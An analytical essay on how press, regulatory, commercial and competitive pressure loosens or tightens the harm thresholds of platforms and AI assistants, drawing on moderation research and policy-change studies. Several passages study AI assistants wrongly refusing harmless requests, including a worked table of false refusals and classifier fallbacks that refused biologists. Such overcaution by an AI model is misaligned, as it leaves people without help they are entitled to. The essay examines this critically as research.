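# How outside pressure changes the harm thresholds of AI assistants

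## What a harm threshold is and where it is set

A harm threshold is the point at which a company treats something as harmful enough to act against it. A social platform such as Facebook or YouTube removes a post or shows it to fewer people. With an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the company has the assistant refuse a request, or it withholds a whole model it considers too dangerous to release. Both kinds of company revise their thresholds, though platforms have done so for twenty years and AI companies for only a few.

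Many revisions follow external pressure, meaning demands or incentives from the press, governments, courts, users, advertisers, investors, rivals or app stores. Pressure can lead the company to loosen a threshold, so that it permits more than before, or to tighten it, so that it permits less. The direction of the pressure can change within a few years, so a regulator or a school that relies on a threshold today has reason to ask how long it will last.

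Platforms have a longer record than AI companies, though the comparison is imperfect. A platform judges what other people have written, while an AI company judges the output of its own product and can change that product. Both have to apply a threshold to far more cases than any staff could read.

### How a platform moderates posts

Moderation starts from written rules. Facebook's content rules grew from 292 words in 2005 to 18,662 in a later version, according to Inserra's *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers* (2024). Inserra worked on content policy at Meta, which owns Facebook, and now argues for free expression at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The rules come in tiers, so a post that meets the basic standard can still fail the stricter one for recommendations or the even stricter one for advertisements.

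Part of a harm threshold can be set in internal guidance that users cannot read. Meta's moderators work from a set of "known questions", one of which defined praise of a terrorist group as content that "makes people think more positively about" it. In 2022 the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to hear appeals, found this definition broader than the published rule. Facebook had put its enforcement guidelines online in 2018 (*Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*), but some of the detail stayed private.

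Software then applies the rules. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. Meta can therefore change the score at which it deletes posts without changing the classifier. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced such a change in January 2025. He said the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking a post down, and called this a "tradeoff" because they would also "catch less bad stuff".

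Human reviewers handle the cases that the technology misses or where it "needs more input", as Meta put it in *How review teams work* (2024). Meta had about 15,000 reviewers in 2022, according to Inserra, and their decisions also become training examples for the classifiers. The last stage is appeal, which Facebook introduced in 2018, initially for posts it had removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. It promised that a person would look at the post again, typically within 24 hours. The Oversight Board sits above that process, but it issued only 75 decisions between the start of 2021 and January 2024. Facebook removed more than 115 million pieces of content in a single quarter of 2023, not counting spam and fake accounts, so the Board can correct a rule but can do little about the error rate.

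### How an AI company limits an assistant

AI companies also begin with written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which mostly forbid things. OpenAI can vary "system" rules by product or by the user's age. Many of the other rules are defaults that customers may change. For certain harmful requests, OpenAI wants its models to either refuse or give a safe completion, which is a partial or redirected answer.

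A written rule affects a model's behaviour only through training, which is imprecise. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explained that it usually writes the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It added that training sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the text, that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, it again acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

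Two further controls, system prompts and separate classifiers, need no retraining. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Separate classifiers check requests or draft answers and can block them. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, distinguish these outside filters from safeguards inside the model, and point out that no human moderator takes part when an assistant produces its answer. Cunningham (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a filter narrow enough to refuse only 0.05% of real traffic. Classifiers can also redirect a request instead of blocking it. When one flags a biology question to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the system passes the question to a less capable model, a switch that Anthropic calls a "fallback".

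Finally, a company can close the accounts of customers who break its usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. OpenAI treats this as separate from its Model Spec, which covers "the model, not the entire product".

### Rule text, enforcement and what users meet

Because a threshold has so many parts, the statement that a company "changed its threshold" is ambiguous. The company may have changed the rule text, which is the published wording, or enforcement, which is what moderators, classifiers and trained models do in practice. The statement may also refer to a change in what users experience, such as more insults in their feed or more refusals.

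Any of these can change while the others stay the same. In March 2026, Meta widened its use of AI in moderation but said that its Community Standards would not change. "The only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies," the company wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). New wording can also appear in the Model Spec before any model follows it. What users encounter can change even when the company does nothing, because people find a phrasing that the classifier misses or start asking about something new. Inserra notes that no platform had a rule about eating laundry detergent until a viral challenge dared people to do it.

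Complaints are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who complains that their post was removed may be objecting to a moderator's mistake, a biased decision, or the correct application of a rule they dislike. Better enforcement would reduce mistakes, but it would also apply the disliked rule more consistently.

For assistants there is an added difficulty, which is that the product's name says little about its settings. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes by layer:

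- At the model layer, the company alters the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training.
- At the system layer, it alters what surrounds the model, such as system prompts, classifiers or the routing that selects which model answers.
- At the surface layer, the chatbot and the programming interface for developers differ under one name, or the company swaps models in the middle of a session.

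A company can do any of these without renaming the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and switched that identifier through ten successive releases in nineteen months. It recorded those switches in public notes. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change a silent update. None of the nine providers they scored ties its content policy to a particular version of a model.

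Claude Fable 5's harm threshold changed over a single summer while its name stayed the same. Anthropic launched the model with cautious classifiers. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it returned in July 2026 with a new classifier after US export controls. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. If a customer had tested Fable 5 in June, the result would no longer have described its threshold in September.

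### What an assistant will do, and what stops a release

The threshold discussed so far mostly applies to single requests and determines what an assistant will say or do for a user. AI companies also set a threshold for whole models, which is the level of danger at which they will not release a model or will release it only with extra protection. OpenAI keeps the two in separate documents, with the Model Spec covering behaviour and the Preparedness Framework covering dangerous capabilities and the safeguards needed for them. The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses.

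Outsiders can observe changes in a behaviour threshold more easily than changes in a release threshold. A company applies its behaviour threshold constantly, so an outsider can test it by sending the same questions every month. The company applies a release threshold only when it has a new model to consider, and it decides largely based on its own tests. If it holds the model back, outsiders can't test it.

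A decision to release a model can depend on the behaviour threshold. In its launch text for Fable 5, Anthropic described the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology as a substantial risk, and judged the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". Strict classifiers were part of the case for release. Loosening them later therefore changes a premise of that decision as well as making the model more convenient to use. Doing so can still be reasonable, and Anthropic wrote in the same text that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it planned to reduce false alarms after launch.

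### The two errors

Every harm threshold lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an invented example, an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the company can choose between two settings of the same classifier.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, of 1,000 | 900 | 750 |
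| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 250 |
| Share of harmless requests wrongly refused | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused, of 999,000 | 19,980 | 4,995 |

Loosening the threshold lets through 150 more harmful requests and avoids refusing 14,985 harmless ones. If *h* is the harm done by letting one harmful request through and *r* is the harm done by one wrongful refusal, the looser setting is better when 150*h* is less than 14,985*r*, or when *h* is less than about 100 times *r*. That condition probably holds for crude jokes, but almost certainly fails for instructions that could help someone spread a disease. Much of the disagreement over thresholds is about the ratio of *h* to *r*, which can't be settled by counting errors.

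Critics on either side will also always have cases to cite. A journalist can still find 100 harmful answers under the strict setting, and a frustrated user can still point to 4,995 pointless refusals under the looser one. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that most refusals are mistakes under both settings (96% under the strict one and 87% under the looser one).

Real systems can do much better than that, but at large scale they still make many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. This is a share of removals, so it should be compared with the 96%, not the 2%. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so it may have been making hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily. Inserra calculates that even if Facebook had been right 99.9% of the time in 2023, it would have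 acted wrongly on nearly half a million items that year.

The one way out of this trade-off is a better classifier, which might stop the same 900 harmful requests while wrongly refusing only 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer false alarms can therefore come from a more accurate classifier, a laxer threshold, or both, and finding out which requires figures for both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests and presents the change as a cut in false positives on topics such as lab results and symptoms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company kept its restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure covers only fallbacks and does not show how many more harmful questions now get a full answer.

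### Yielding and learning

A company that moves a threshold under pressure may be learning or yielding. It is learning if it concludes from evidence that the old setting served its stated aims badly, and yielding if it moves because someone can penalize it for keeping that setting. The test is whether the company would have made the same change with the same evidence and no pressure. Outsiders cannot run that test, and people inside the company may not know the answer either.

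The two look alike partly because people who press a company often bring it real evidence. For example, the new Fable 5 classifier of July 2026 blocks the jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that had prompted the export controls, so the government's pressure arrived together with proof of a flaw. Companies also use the same vocabulary for both. The National News Desk reported in *Meta says it's moderating too harshly with more scrutiny coming* (2024) that Meta called its error rates "too high" in December 2024, just as it faced more scrutiny from the incoming Trump administration. By Meta's own estimate the errors were real, and they had presumably been real before the election too.

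A political motive does not make a change bad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote of Meta's new rules that it backs moves towards free expression on platforms "regardless of their political motivation" (EFF, 2025). It also hoped that Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, "and not just to hot-button U.S. political topics". Uniform application is also a test of such a change, because a company that has learned its filters make too many mistakes should fix them for people without political influence too.

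Other signs help, though none is conclusive. One is whether the company gathered evidence before it decided. Inserra describes how Meta came to allow favourable posts about drugs such as ayahuasca and peyote in religious settings. The push came from outside, in a recommendation from the Oversight Board, but Inserra's team then surveyed the medical literature, consulted groups from drug regulators to traditional healers, and put several options to Meta's policy leadership. Meta let people promote a select list of these substances but kept the ban on selling them, and a change that narrow looks like learning. Another sign is whether the company announced its plans beforehand, as Anthropic did when it said at launch that it would work on Fable 5's false alarms.

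In some cases there are signs both that a company yielded to pressure and that it was persuaded. Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards that made it less useful for building competing AI models. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected on 9 June that a developer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model was confused or secretly restricted. Anthropic apologised within days, in a statement that Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted on his blog on 11 June. Anthropic called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would now show users each time one took effect. The speed of this response suggests that Anthropic yielded to pressure. But the objection was a good one, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy while keeping the restriction, which is roughly what a company persuaded by the argument would have done.

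## Theories of how pressure moves company rules

Scholars of media and organisations have described several ways outside pressure can change a company's rules. Most of these theories predate AI assistants, and some predate the internet. They overlap, and more than one can apply to the same change. But they make different predictions about which way a threshold will move, how soon, and whether outsiders will notice, so evidence about real changes can favour some over others.

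### Public shocks and the press

Ananny and Gillespie (2016), in *Public Platforms*, describe a cycle that begins with a "public shock", an incident that draws widely visible criticism, calls into question how a platform works, and challenges its owners to behave differently. The shock may come from an event outside the platform (a storm), content on it (a beheading video), or a press report about its inner workings. If critics then push hard enough, the company makes an exception to its normal practice.

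Their main example is Uber, whose software raises fares automatically when demand for cars is high. After Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, many fares reportedly more than doubled. Uber first defended the increases as a way to bring out more drivers. On 1 November it suspended them, promised drivers twice their normal fee and gave up its own cut. The offer reportedly cost Uber $100,000 before it ended a day later. New York's attorney general opened an investigation, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to cap its fares in emergencies. It extended the cap to the rest of the United States but not to other countries. The cycle began again in Sydney that December, when a gunman took hostages and fares for people leaving the area rose to as much as four times the usual level.

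The cap was modest, keeping emergency fares below those of the three most expensive days of the previous two months. Ananny and Gillespie infer, without citing internal evidence, that Uber "almost certainly" studied its past prices to find a limit that would rarely apply. Later, with a blizzard approaching New York, Uber said it would apply the cap only if the state declared an emergency.

Ananny and Gillespie conclude that public outcries are a poor way to govern platforms. An outcry usually concerns one company and one incident, and it subsides once the company responds or the press moves on. The resulting exception to the rules is narrow, often on the company's own terms, and can be "quietly undone in the future". This implies that an outcry would change an AI assistant's harm threshold quickly and publicly, but for little more than the incident itself, and that the change would be most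 likely to be reversed once attention has gone. Whether the pressure is to tighten or loosen the threshold depends on the complaint. A beheading video leads to demands for stricter rules, while the deletion of a famous war photograph would lead to demands for looser ones.

Companies that run software that learns can also answer critics by saying that the system is still improving. When Google's image-recognition tool labelled Black people as gorillas, Google apologised and treated the criticism as input for improving the system. An AI company can nearly always give this answer, and it is often true. This is one more reason why outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned from criticism or given in to pressure.

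Agenda-setting theory focuses on the build-up of news coverage more than on single incidents. It holds that the more often and prominently journalists cover an issue, the more important the public and policy-makers take it to be. The same may hold for company executives, who tend to leave a working arrangement alone until they notice a problem. Repeated criticism draws their attention to the problem and threatens the company's standing with users, investors and officials. On this account, a rule change becomes more likely as critical coverage accumulates, which researchers can check against the dates of past changes. The theory doesn't predict whether rules will become stricter or looser, but it implies that companies will neglect harms that get little coverage. If two harms are equally serious and journalists write about only one of them, the theory predicts that the company will act on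 that one first.

### Users, advertisers and rivals

Platforms also have commercial reasons to moderate. *Content Moderation Under Pressure* (Schoof, 2021), a master's thesis that reviews the research on these motives, presents the usual argument that platforms earn money from advertising, advertising needs users, and users leave a site full of abuse. It also presents the objection that divisive posts attract more attention and clicks, so a company that cared only about revenue might do better to keep them up. Platforms still remove a good deal of divisive material, perhaps partly because the people who write the rules feel responsible and partly because advertisers dislike appearing beside offensive posts.

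Dependence on revenue therefore does not consistently push the threshold in one direction. On this theory, the threshold should move towards what the group that can withdraw the most money wants, and it should follow contracts and user numbers more closely than press coverage. These changes may also be hard to see, because a company that adjusts a classifier to keep users engaged has little reason to announce it, whereas an advertisers' boycott is public.

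Rivals also exert pressure, even when they demand nothing. *The iron cage revisited* (2000), an article by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell first published in 1983, names three processes that make organisations in a field more alike. "Coercive" pressure comes from governments or from organisations that others depend on. "Mimetic" change occurs when organisations copy others because they are unsure what works. "Normative" change comes through the professions, as people with similar training bring similar standards to different employers. Among AI companies, examples of the three might be an app store's conditions, a copied age limit, and safety researchers who move between laboratories.

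Caplan and boyd (2018), in *Isomorphism through algorithms*, apply this theory to news publishers that relied on Facebook for readers. In August 2014 Facebook changed its feed to demote "click-bait" headlines. Over two months, Upworthy lost 46% of its traffic from Facebook, and its co-founder Eli Pariser began to measure success by the time readers spent on a story, as Facebook did. Other publishers copied those that had done well under Facebook's system. These publishers were adapting to a platform, so their behavior doesn't show that platforms copy one another's harm thresholds. The closer parallel in AI is a small firm that builds on a large developer's model and takes on that developer's threshold.

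Companies may also set similar thresholds because they copy one another. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examined how firms chose investment bankers to advise them on 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Firms copied choices that were common, choices made by firms with particular traits, and choices that had turned out well. Uncertainty strengthened the copying of common choices and some of the copying based on firms' traits, but not the copying based on results. Choosing a banker is very different from setting a harm threshold, but if the pattern carries over, AI companies that are unsure about a risk will tend to adopt the most common setting, whether or not it has worked best. Their changes should then cluster after a leading company changes its threshold, and such a cluster would be weak evidence that the companies had all learned the same lesson.

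### Promises that become expensive

Companies often promise restraint before it would cost them anything. Suppose an AI developer promises to hold back any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon until certain safeguards are ready. While no model comes close to that ability, the promise earns goodwill from governments and employees without reducing revenue. Two years later a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards are late, and a rival is already selling a comparable model. Suppose keeping the promise would now cost $500 million in lost revenue, and breaking it would cost $100 million through damage to the company's reputation. A company that weighs only those two sums will break the promise or, more likely, rewrite it to allow the release.

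Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. In the simplest version, a company keeps a promise as long as breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. External pressure tends to be strongest when the company makes the promise, which is often when the promise is easiest to keep. Managers who later break it may have meant it at the time and then faced a harder choice than they expected.

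*The Problem of Platform Self-control*, a book chapter on platform governance, opens with the example of Facebook, which realised soon after the 2016 US election, at the latest, that a large group of trolls, some in Russian pay, was working in Donald Trump's favour. According to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, it took some measures to protect the public years later, during 2020. A company that knows about a harm may still not act if doing so would reduce short-term profit or provoke powerful politicians. Another whistleblower recalled that when employees asked why Facebook did nothing about misinformation from the far-right publisher Breitbart, its head of policy asked whether they wanted a fight with Steve Bannon, who had run the site.

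In both the public-shock account and the commitment problem, a company's promise can weaken over time. The public-shock account places the danger at the point when attention fades, while the commitment problem places it at the point when the company first has to give something up to keep the promise, even if the press is watching closely. A promise that a company has kept for ten years without having to give anything up is therefore little evidence that the promise will last. Open breaches should also be rare, because the company controls the text and can change it beforehand.

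### Displayed rules and actual practice

A company can also satisfy outside pressure by adopting a rule, then carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and resources. But following them closely can get in the way of the work, and checking whether people follow them would make failures to follow them public.

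Organisations deal with this by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure on display while letting everyday activity vary. They also make their goals vague and avoid measuring results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along with this, since they also find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect. Decoupling doesn't require fraud, since staff may believe in the formal structure and work harder because of it. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether the overall effect is good.

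Decoupling implies that the written rule for a harm threshold stays the same or gets stricter while enforcement loosens. Meyer and Rowan expect structure and practice to be more closely linked where customers can easily evaluate an organisation's output. Anyone can send an assistant a set of questions and count the refusals, but few outsiders can check how a company decided that a model was safe to release. If the theory is right, the gap between text and practice should be wider for release thresholds than for refusals.

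In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compares successive versions of AI safety frameworks and draws a further prediction from Meyer and Rowan and from the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson. A company that separates what it displays from what it does should be less open about unfavourable changes than about favourable ones. Silent changes, meaning material changes that the company's own account of the revision doesn't identify, should therefore loosen the framework more often than chance would suggest.

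Silent changes can also arise by accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In Zhu's summary, specialisation prevented any part of the organisation from seeing all its deviations together. Similarly, the people who write a company's list of changes know which changes they intended, but leave out any they didn't notice. This explanation predicts patchy disclosure with no particular direction, so the direction of silent changes in safety frameworks can help distinguish between the two explanations.

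That test has a confound, though. Editors may remember the commitments they worked hard to add and overlook those they trimmed while shortening a document. Weakenings would then go unmentioned more often even if nobody wanted to hide them. A strong tendency for weakenings to go unmentioned would still support decoupling, but it wouldn't prove intent.

### From platforms to AI assistants

All of this bears on assistants only if AI companies resemble platforms in the relevant ways. The argument that they do has four premises:

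1. AI companies, like platforms, are private businesses with wide discretion over their harm thresholds.
2. They answer to many of the same governments, journalists and users.
3. They can revise a threshold quickly.
4. Platforms in this position have moved their thresholds when the pressure on them changed.

This argument implies that AI companies will probably change their rules under pressure too. It doesn't cover the direction of the change, which depends on who is applying pressure at the time.

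The first premise is true of most refusals, since no law specifies when an AI assistant must refuse an insulting joke or a question about explosives in a novel. Companies have somewhat less discretion over safety frameworks. As Zhu notes, the European Union and California both regulate how companies revise them, and California requires companies to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change. A company that must explain a change is still largely free to make it. The second premise is easy to support, because Google and Meta run both platforms and assistants. The third is true of classifiers and system prompts, as Anthropic showed when it changed Claude Fable 5's threshold within one summer. The fourth is a historical claim and needs evidence from cases.

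The premises also leave out differences between platforms and assistants, which don't all point the same way. The most obvious is that a platform hosts what other people write, whereas an assistant writes its own answers. In the United States, Section 230 gives platforms broad immunity for their users' posts. It may not protect a company whose own product produced the words, and the parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI* are suing over what ChatGPT told their son. A lawsuit can continue for years after reporters have lost interest, so the threat of damages gives a company a lasting reason to keep a tightened threshold. Liability should make thresholds more stable where the harm falls on an identifiable user, as with self-harm. It should have much less effect on thresholds for political bias and other diffuse harms, where nobody can easily show an injury.

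Ananny and Gillespie observed that personalised feeds make it hard for users to know how widespread a problem is. Conversations with an assistant are even more private, because usually nobody else sees them. Fewer incidents will reach the press, so companies should make fewer sudden changes in response to outcry. Fewer people will also notice if a company gradually allows more. Users can publish their transcripts and researchers can run their own tests, which limits the effect, but on balance privacy should make it easier for thresholds to loosen slowly.

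How an AI company makes money also affects its rules. To the extent that it relies on subscriptions and business contracts, it avoids the pressure that social media companies face from advertisers who object to appearing beside offensive posts. Business customers want predictable behaviour and may insist on notice of changes, which favours stable rules. But pointless refusals waste their time, and they can switch to a rival. This should steadily push companies to loosen their rules on ordinary professional requests, with less effect on sensitive consumer topics. Some assistants now carry advertising, which exposes their companies to pressure from advertisers as well.

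Training should make harm thresholds fairly stable while a company keeps the same model, but less stable when it moves to a new one. A platform can rewrite a rule in an afternoon, whereas an AI company has to train part of its threshold into the model, with imprecise results. The company can still change the classifiers and system prompts around the model at any time. But each new model goes through training again and may come out stricter or looser than the last, without anyone having decided that it should.

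As models become more capable, the same rule can cover a growing risk, a problem for which platforms offer no close precedent. In the invented example of a classifier with two settings, the looser one was better as long as *h*, the harm from letting one harmful request through, stayed below about 100 times *r*, the harm from one wrongful refusal. Suppose today's model answers dangerous questions so vaguely that *h* is 60*r*, which makes the looser setting better. If the next model gives better instructions and *h* rises to 150*r*, the strict setting becomes the better choice.

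Even if its values stay the same, a company that wants to maintain the same level of protection may have to tighten its threshold or improve its classifier with each new model. This should make thresholds less stable, often for good reasons. It also means that keeping a rule unchanged doesn't prove that safety is unchanged, and that a company under commercial pressure will usually have a respectable technical reason to reopen its rules.

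Finally, some misuse of AI could be catastrophic. Public shock can correct a company's rules only if an incident is bad enough to notice and small enough to recover from. If the first serious incident is an engineered pandemic, the correction comes too late. Until then, the threshold that guards against it has visible drawbacks, such as biologists being refused help, but no visible benefits. This is a severe commitment problem, and it should make such thresholds less stable when nothing outside the company supports them. Governments can provide that support before any disaster, as the United States did when it put export controls on Fable 5.

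The ban on weapons instructions will probably last, because almost nobody campaigns for access to them. Outside pressure should instead affect how assistants handle legitimate biology questions that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards fits this prediction, though it is a single case and a more accurate classifier could also explain it.

### Predictions for AI assistants

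Several mechanisms may contribute to a single change, so the pattern across many changes will be more informative than any one of them.

| Mechanism | Direction | Timing | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shock | Whichever way the critics demand, on a narrow topic | Soon after the incident, with a risk of reversal once attention fades | Announced at first, reversed quietly |
| Agenda-setting | Either, on topics that journalists cover | After critical coverage has built up | Public, since it answers public criticism |
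| Users and advertisers | Towards the group that can withdraw the most revenue | Follows contracts and user numbers | Often unannounced |
| Imitation of rivals | The same as the leading company | In clusters after that company moves | Visible enough for rivals to copy |
| Commitment problem | Looser | When keeping the promise first becomes costly | A revised text, with few open breaches |
| Decoupling | Practice looser than the text | When following the text gets in the way of the work | Loosenings less visible than tightenings, especially where outsiders can't test |
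| Structural secrecy | Either | At any large revision | Patchy, with no consistent direction |

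## Statistical studies of platform rule changes

To test these theories, researchers need to know when platforms changed their rules, but old versions tend to vanish from companies' websites. The Platform Governance Archive, a database at the University of Bremen, collects successive versions of platforms' published policies but doesn't cover enforcement. *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance* (Marchal, Hoes and colleagues, 2025) uses the archive to test whether bad press makes a rule change more likely.

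### Bad press and the timing of changes

Marchal and colleagues counted 252 substantive policy changes between early 2007 and early 2021: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube. They compared the dates of these changes with coverage in 19,560 articles from 26 American and British news outlets whose headlines named one of the three platforms. A classifier rated 34% of the articles as negative, meaning they criticised something the company had done or failed to do. Most of the criticism concerned Facebook, and it increased after the 2018 reports that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data.

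The researchers assumed that one critical article rarely leads a company to change a policy but that a long run of them might. For each platform, they kept a running total of negative coverage and reset it to zero whenever the platform changed a policy. They then fitted a recurrent-event survival model. Survival models estimate the time until an event, such as a patient's death, and the recurrent-event kind allows the event to happen more than once. Here the event is a policy change, and the model relates the time until the next change to the negative coverage since the last one.

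The results are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies the hazard, which is roughly the chance that a platform will change a policy in the coming week. The last column of this table applies each ratio to a hypothetical platform with a 5% chance of a change that week.

| Condition | Hazard ratio | The 5% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of accumulated negative coverage | 1.06 | 5.3% |
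| One more unit of accumulated non-negative coverage | 0.97 | 4.9% |
| One more unit of total news coverage | 0.98 | 4.9% |
| One more unit of regulatory pressure | 0.87 | 4.4% |
| A rival has changed its policies during the same wait | 0.68 | 3.4% |

The ratio of 1.06 compounds with each additional unit of negative coverage. Ten more units multiply the chance by 1.06 to the tenth power, or about 1.79, so 5% becomes about 9%. This assumes everything else stays constant, but ten more articles may also add ten units to total coverage. Total coverage has a ratio of 0.98, so the combined factor would then be about 1.46.

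Marchal and colleagues expected a company's profits to affect how strongly it responds, but found no statistically significant difference. They also expected a stronger response to articles about a platform's own policies and strategy, but the ratio for those was 1.05, much the same as for negative coverage in general. This result fits poorly with the simplest version of agenda-setting theory, in which executives act on the particular issue journalists write about, and better with a general concern for the company's reputation.

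The link was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous policy change and lasted until about 32 weeks after it. The estimate then turned negative and became much less certain. One possible reason for the early link is that a revision that fails to satisfy critics soon leads to another. Companies may also make several changes during one crisis.

This pattern also violates the model's proportional-hazards assumption, which is that a given amount of bad press has the same proportional effect however long the platform has gone without a change. The 1.06 is therefore a kind of average over an effect that is stronger early on and later disappears, and the figure of 1.79 for ten units is only a rough guide.

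### What the press result leaves open

Marchal and colleagues did not record whether each change loosened or tightened a rule, which is the study's biggest gap as evidence on the stability of harm thresholds. They also did not match the subject of the news coverage to the subject of the change. If newspapers criticised Facebook over hate speech and Facebook then revised its privacy policy, the model would count the revision as a response. The 252 changes include revisions to privacy policies and terms of service as well as content rules. The study left out YouTube's community guidelines.

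Marchal and colleagues say that their study can't show causation. They checked whether policy changes were causing the bad press and found no sign of it over the following one to four weeks. But a scandal can lead to critical articles and a rule change independently, for example when a company's own staff find the problem before reporters do. Controls for total coverage and for rivals' changes only partly address this possibility.

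Platforms also revise their policies so often that a single change soon after a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal caused it. Facebook's 126 changes come to about nine a year. If they had fallen at random, about 90% of three-month periods would have contained at least one.

Facebook is an extreme case, but platforms normally revise their terms often. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* (Ireland and Beelen, 2026) covers 861 terms of use from 50 platforms between 1999 and 2025. On average, a platform updated its terms 1.42 times a year. At that rate, about 30% of three-month periods would contain an update by chance. Negotiated contracts such as government bonds change much more slowly, because companies and governments tend to reuse old wording. A platform can rewrite its terms easily and without anyone else's agreement. AI companies can do the same with their usage policies, so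 we should expect them to make frequent revisions even when outside pressure is low.

### Regulators and rivals

The hazard ratios for government pressure and for copying between platforms are both below 1, contrary to the common belief that these lead platforms to change their rules. In the University of Bremen's *The (Lacking) Accountability of Social Media Platforms*, Christian Katzenbach, who co-wrote the study, himself credits "intense public and legislative pressure" for platforms' efforts against problems such as disinformation.

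The ratio for regulation is hard to believe as a simple causal effect, because it would mean that ten units of regulatory pressure cut the chance of a policy change to about a quarter of what it was. The way Marchal and colleagues measured regulatory pressure may explain some of this result. They counted news articles that mentioned regulatory action against a platform, not laws, fines or private demands from officials.

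Many of those articles must also have been negative, and so raised both totals. If the units are comparable, a critical article about a regulator has a combined ratio of 1.06 times 0.87, or about 0.92. The result may therefore mean only that platforms react less quickly to this kind of bad press than to other kinds. A company under investigation may not want to rewrite a disputed rule, since doing so could look like an admission. A proposed law can take years to pass, and a company has little reason to comply before it must. A model of the time between consecutive changes is poorly suited to detecting such a slow response.

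The ratio for rivals is also weak evidence against imitation. The rival's change could be about anything, so if Twitter amended its privacy policy and Facebook had no reason to follow, that would still count as a failure to copy. The ratio may also reflect a statistical artefact. If the variable describes the whole wait instead of each week within it, longer waits will include more changes by rivals simply because rivals had more time to make them. The ratio would then fall below 1 even if the platforms ignored one another.

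### Counting announcements

*All Change, No Fix* (2021), which the American advocacy group MapLight published under the name Decode Democracy, lists at least 321 changes that nine platforms announced between August 2019 and January 2021. Facebook made 110 of them in those eighteen months, nearly as many as the 126 that Marchal and colleagues found in its policy documents over fourteen years. The total depends heavily on whether one counts announcements or changes to policy documents.

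Elections and other civic matters accounted for 123 of the 321 changes, public health for 53, and violence and extremism for 43. Many changes came late. Of Facebook's 33 changes on civic matters, 27 followed the Iowa caucuses of February 2020, which opened the presidential primaries. Facebook adopted a policy against vaccine disinformation less than two weeks before the first American vaccines were distributed. Decode Democracy concluded that platforms react to crises and public pressure instead of anticipating harm.

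The dates are consistent with that conclusion but do little to test it. Those eighteen months included a pandemic, mass protests and a presidential election, so nearly any change would have come soon after some crisis. Decode Democracy was also campaigning for new laws, and its count does not separate loosening from tightening. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for hand sanitiser, disinfecting wipes and coronavirus test kits, and in August it repealed the ban. This method would count those as two changes, although the second restored the original threshold.

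Counts of announcements also miss changes that companies don't announce. In October 2025, YouTube removed colloidal silver, a liquid that some people sell as a cure, from its list of harmful substances. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, classifies this in its *Study* as a change made without advance notice and disclosed only in the policy itself.

### Which way the rules moved

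Researchers who read the platforms' rules can say more about the direction of change, but less about its causes. In *How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time*, Dubois and Reepschlager (2024) compared Facebook, Twitter and Reddit from 2005 to 2020 and found that the definitions of harassment and hate speech became more complex in phases. The companies at first made users responsible for dealing with abuse, and later extended that responsibility to themselves, their technology and outside groups. A more complex definition isn't necessarily stricter, since some of the added detail may be exceptions.

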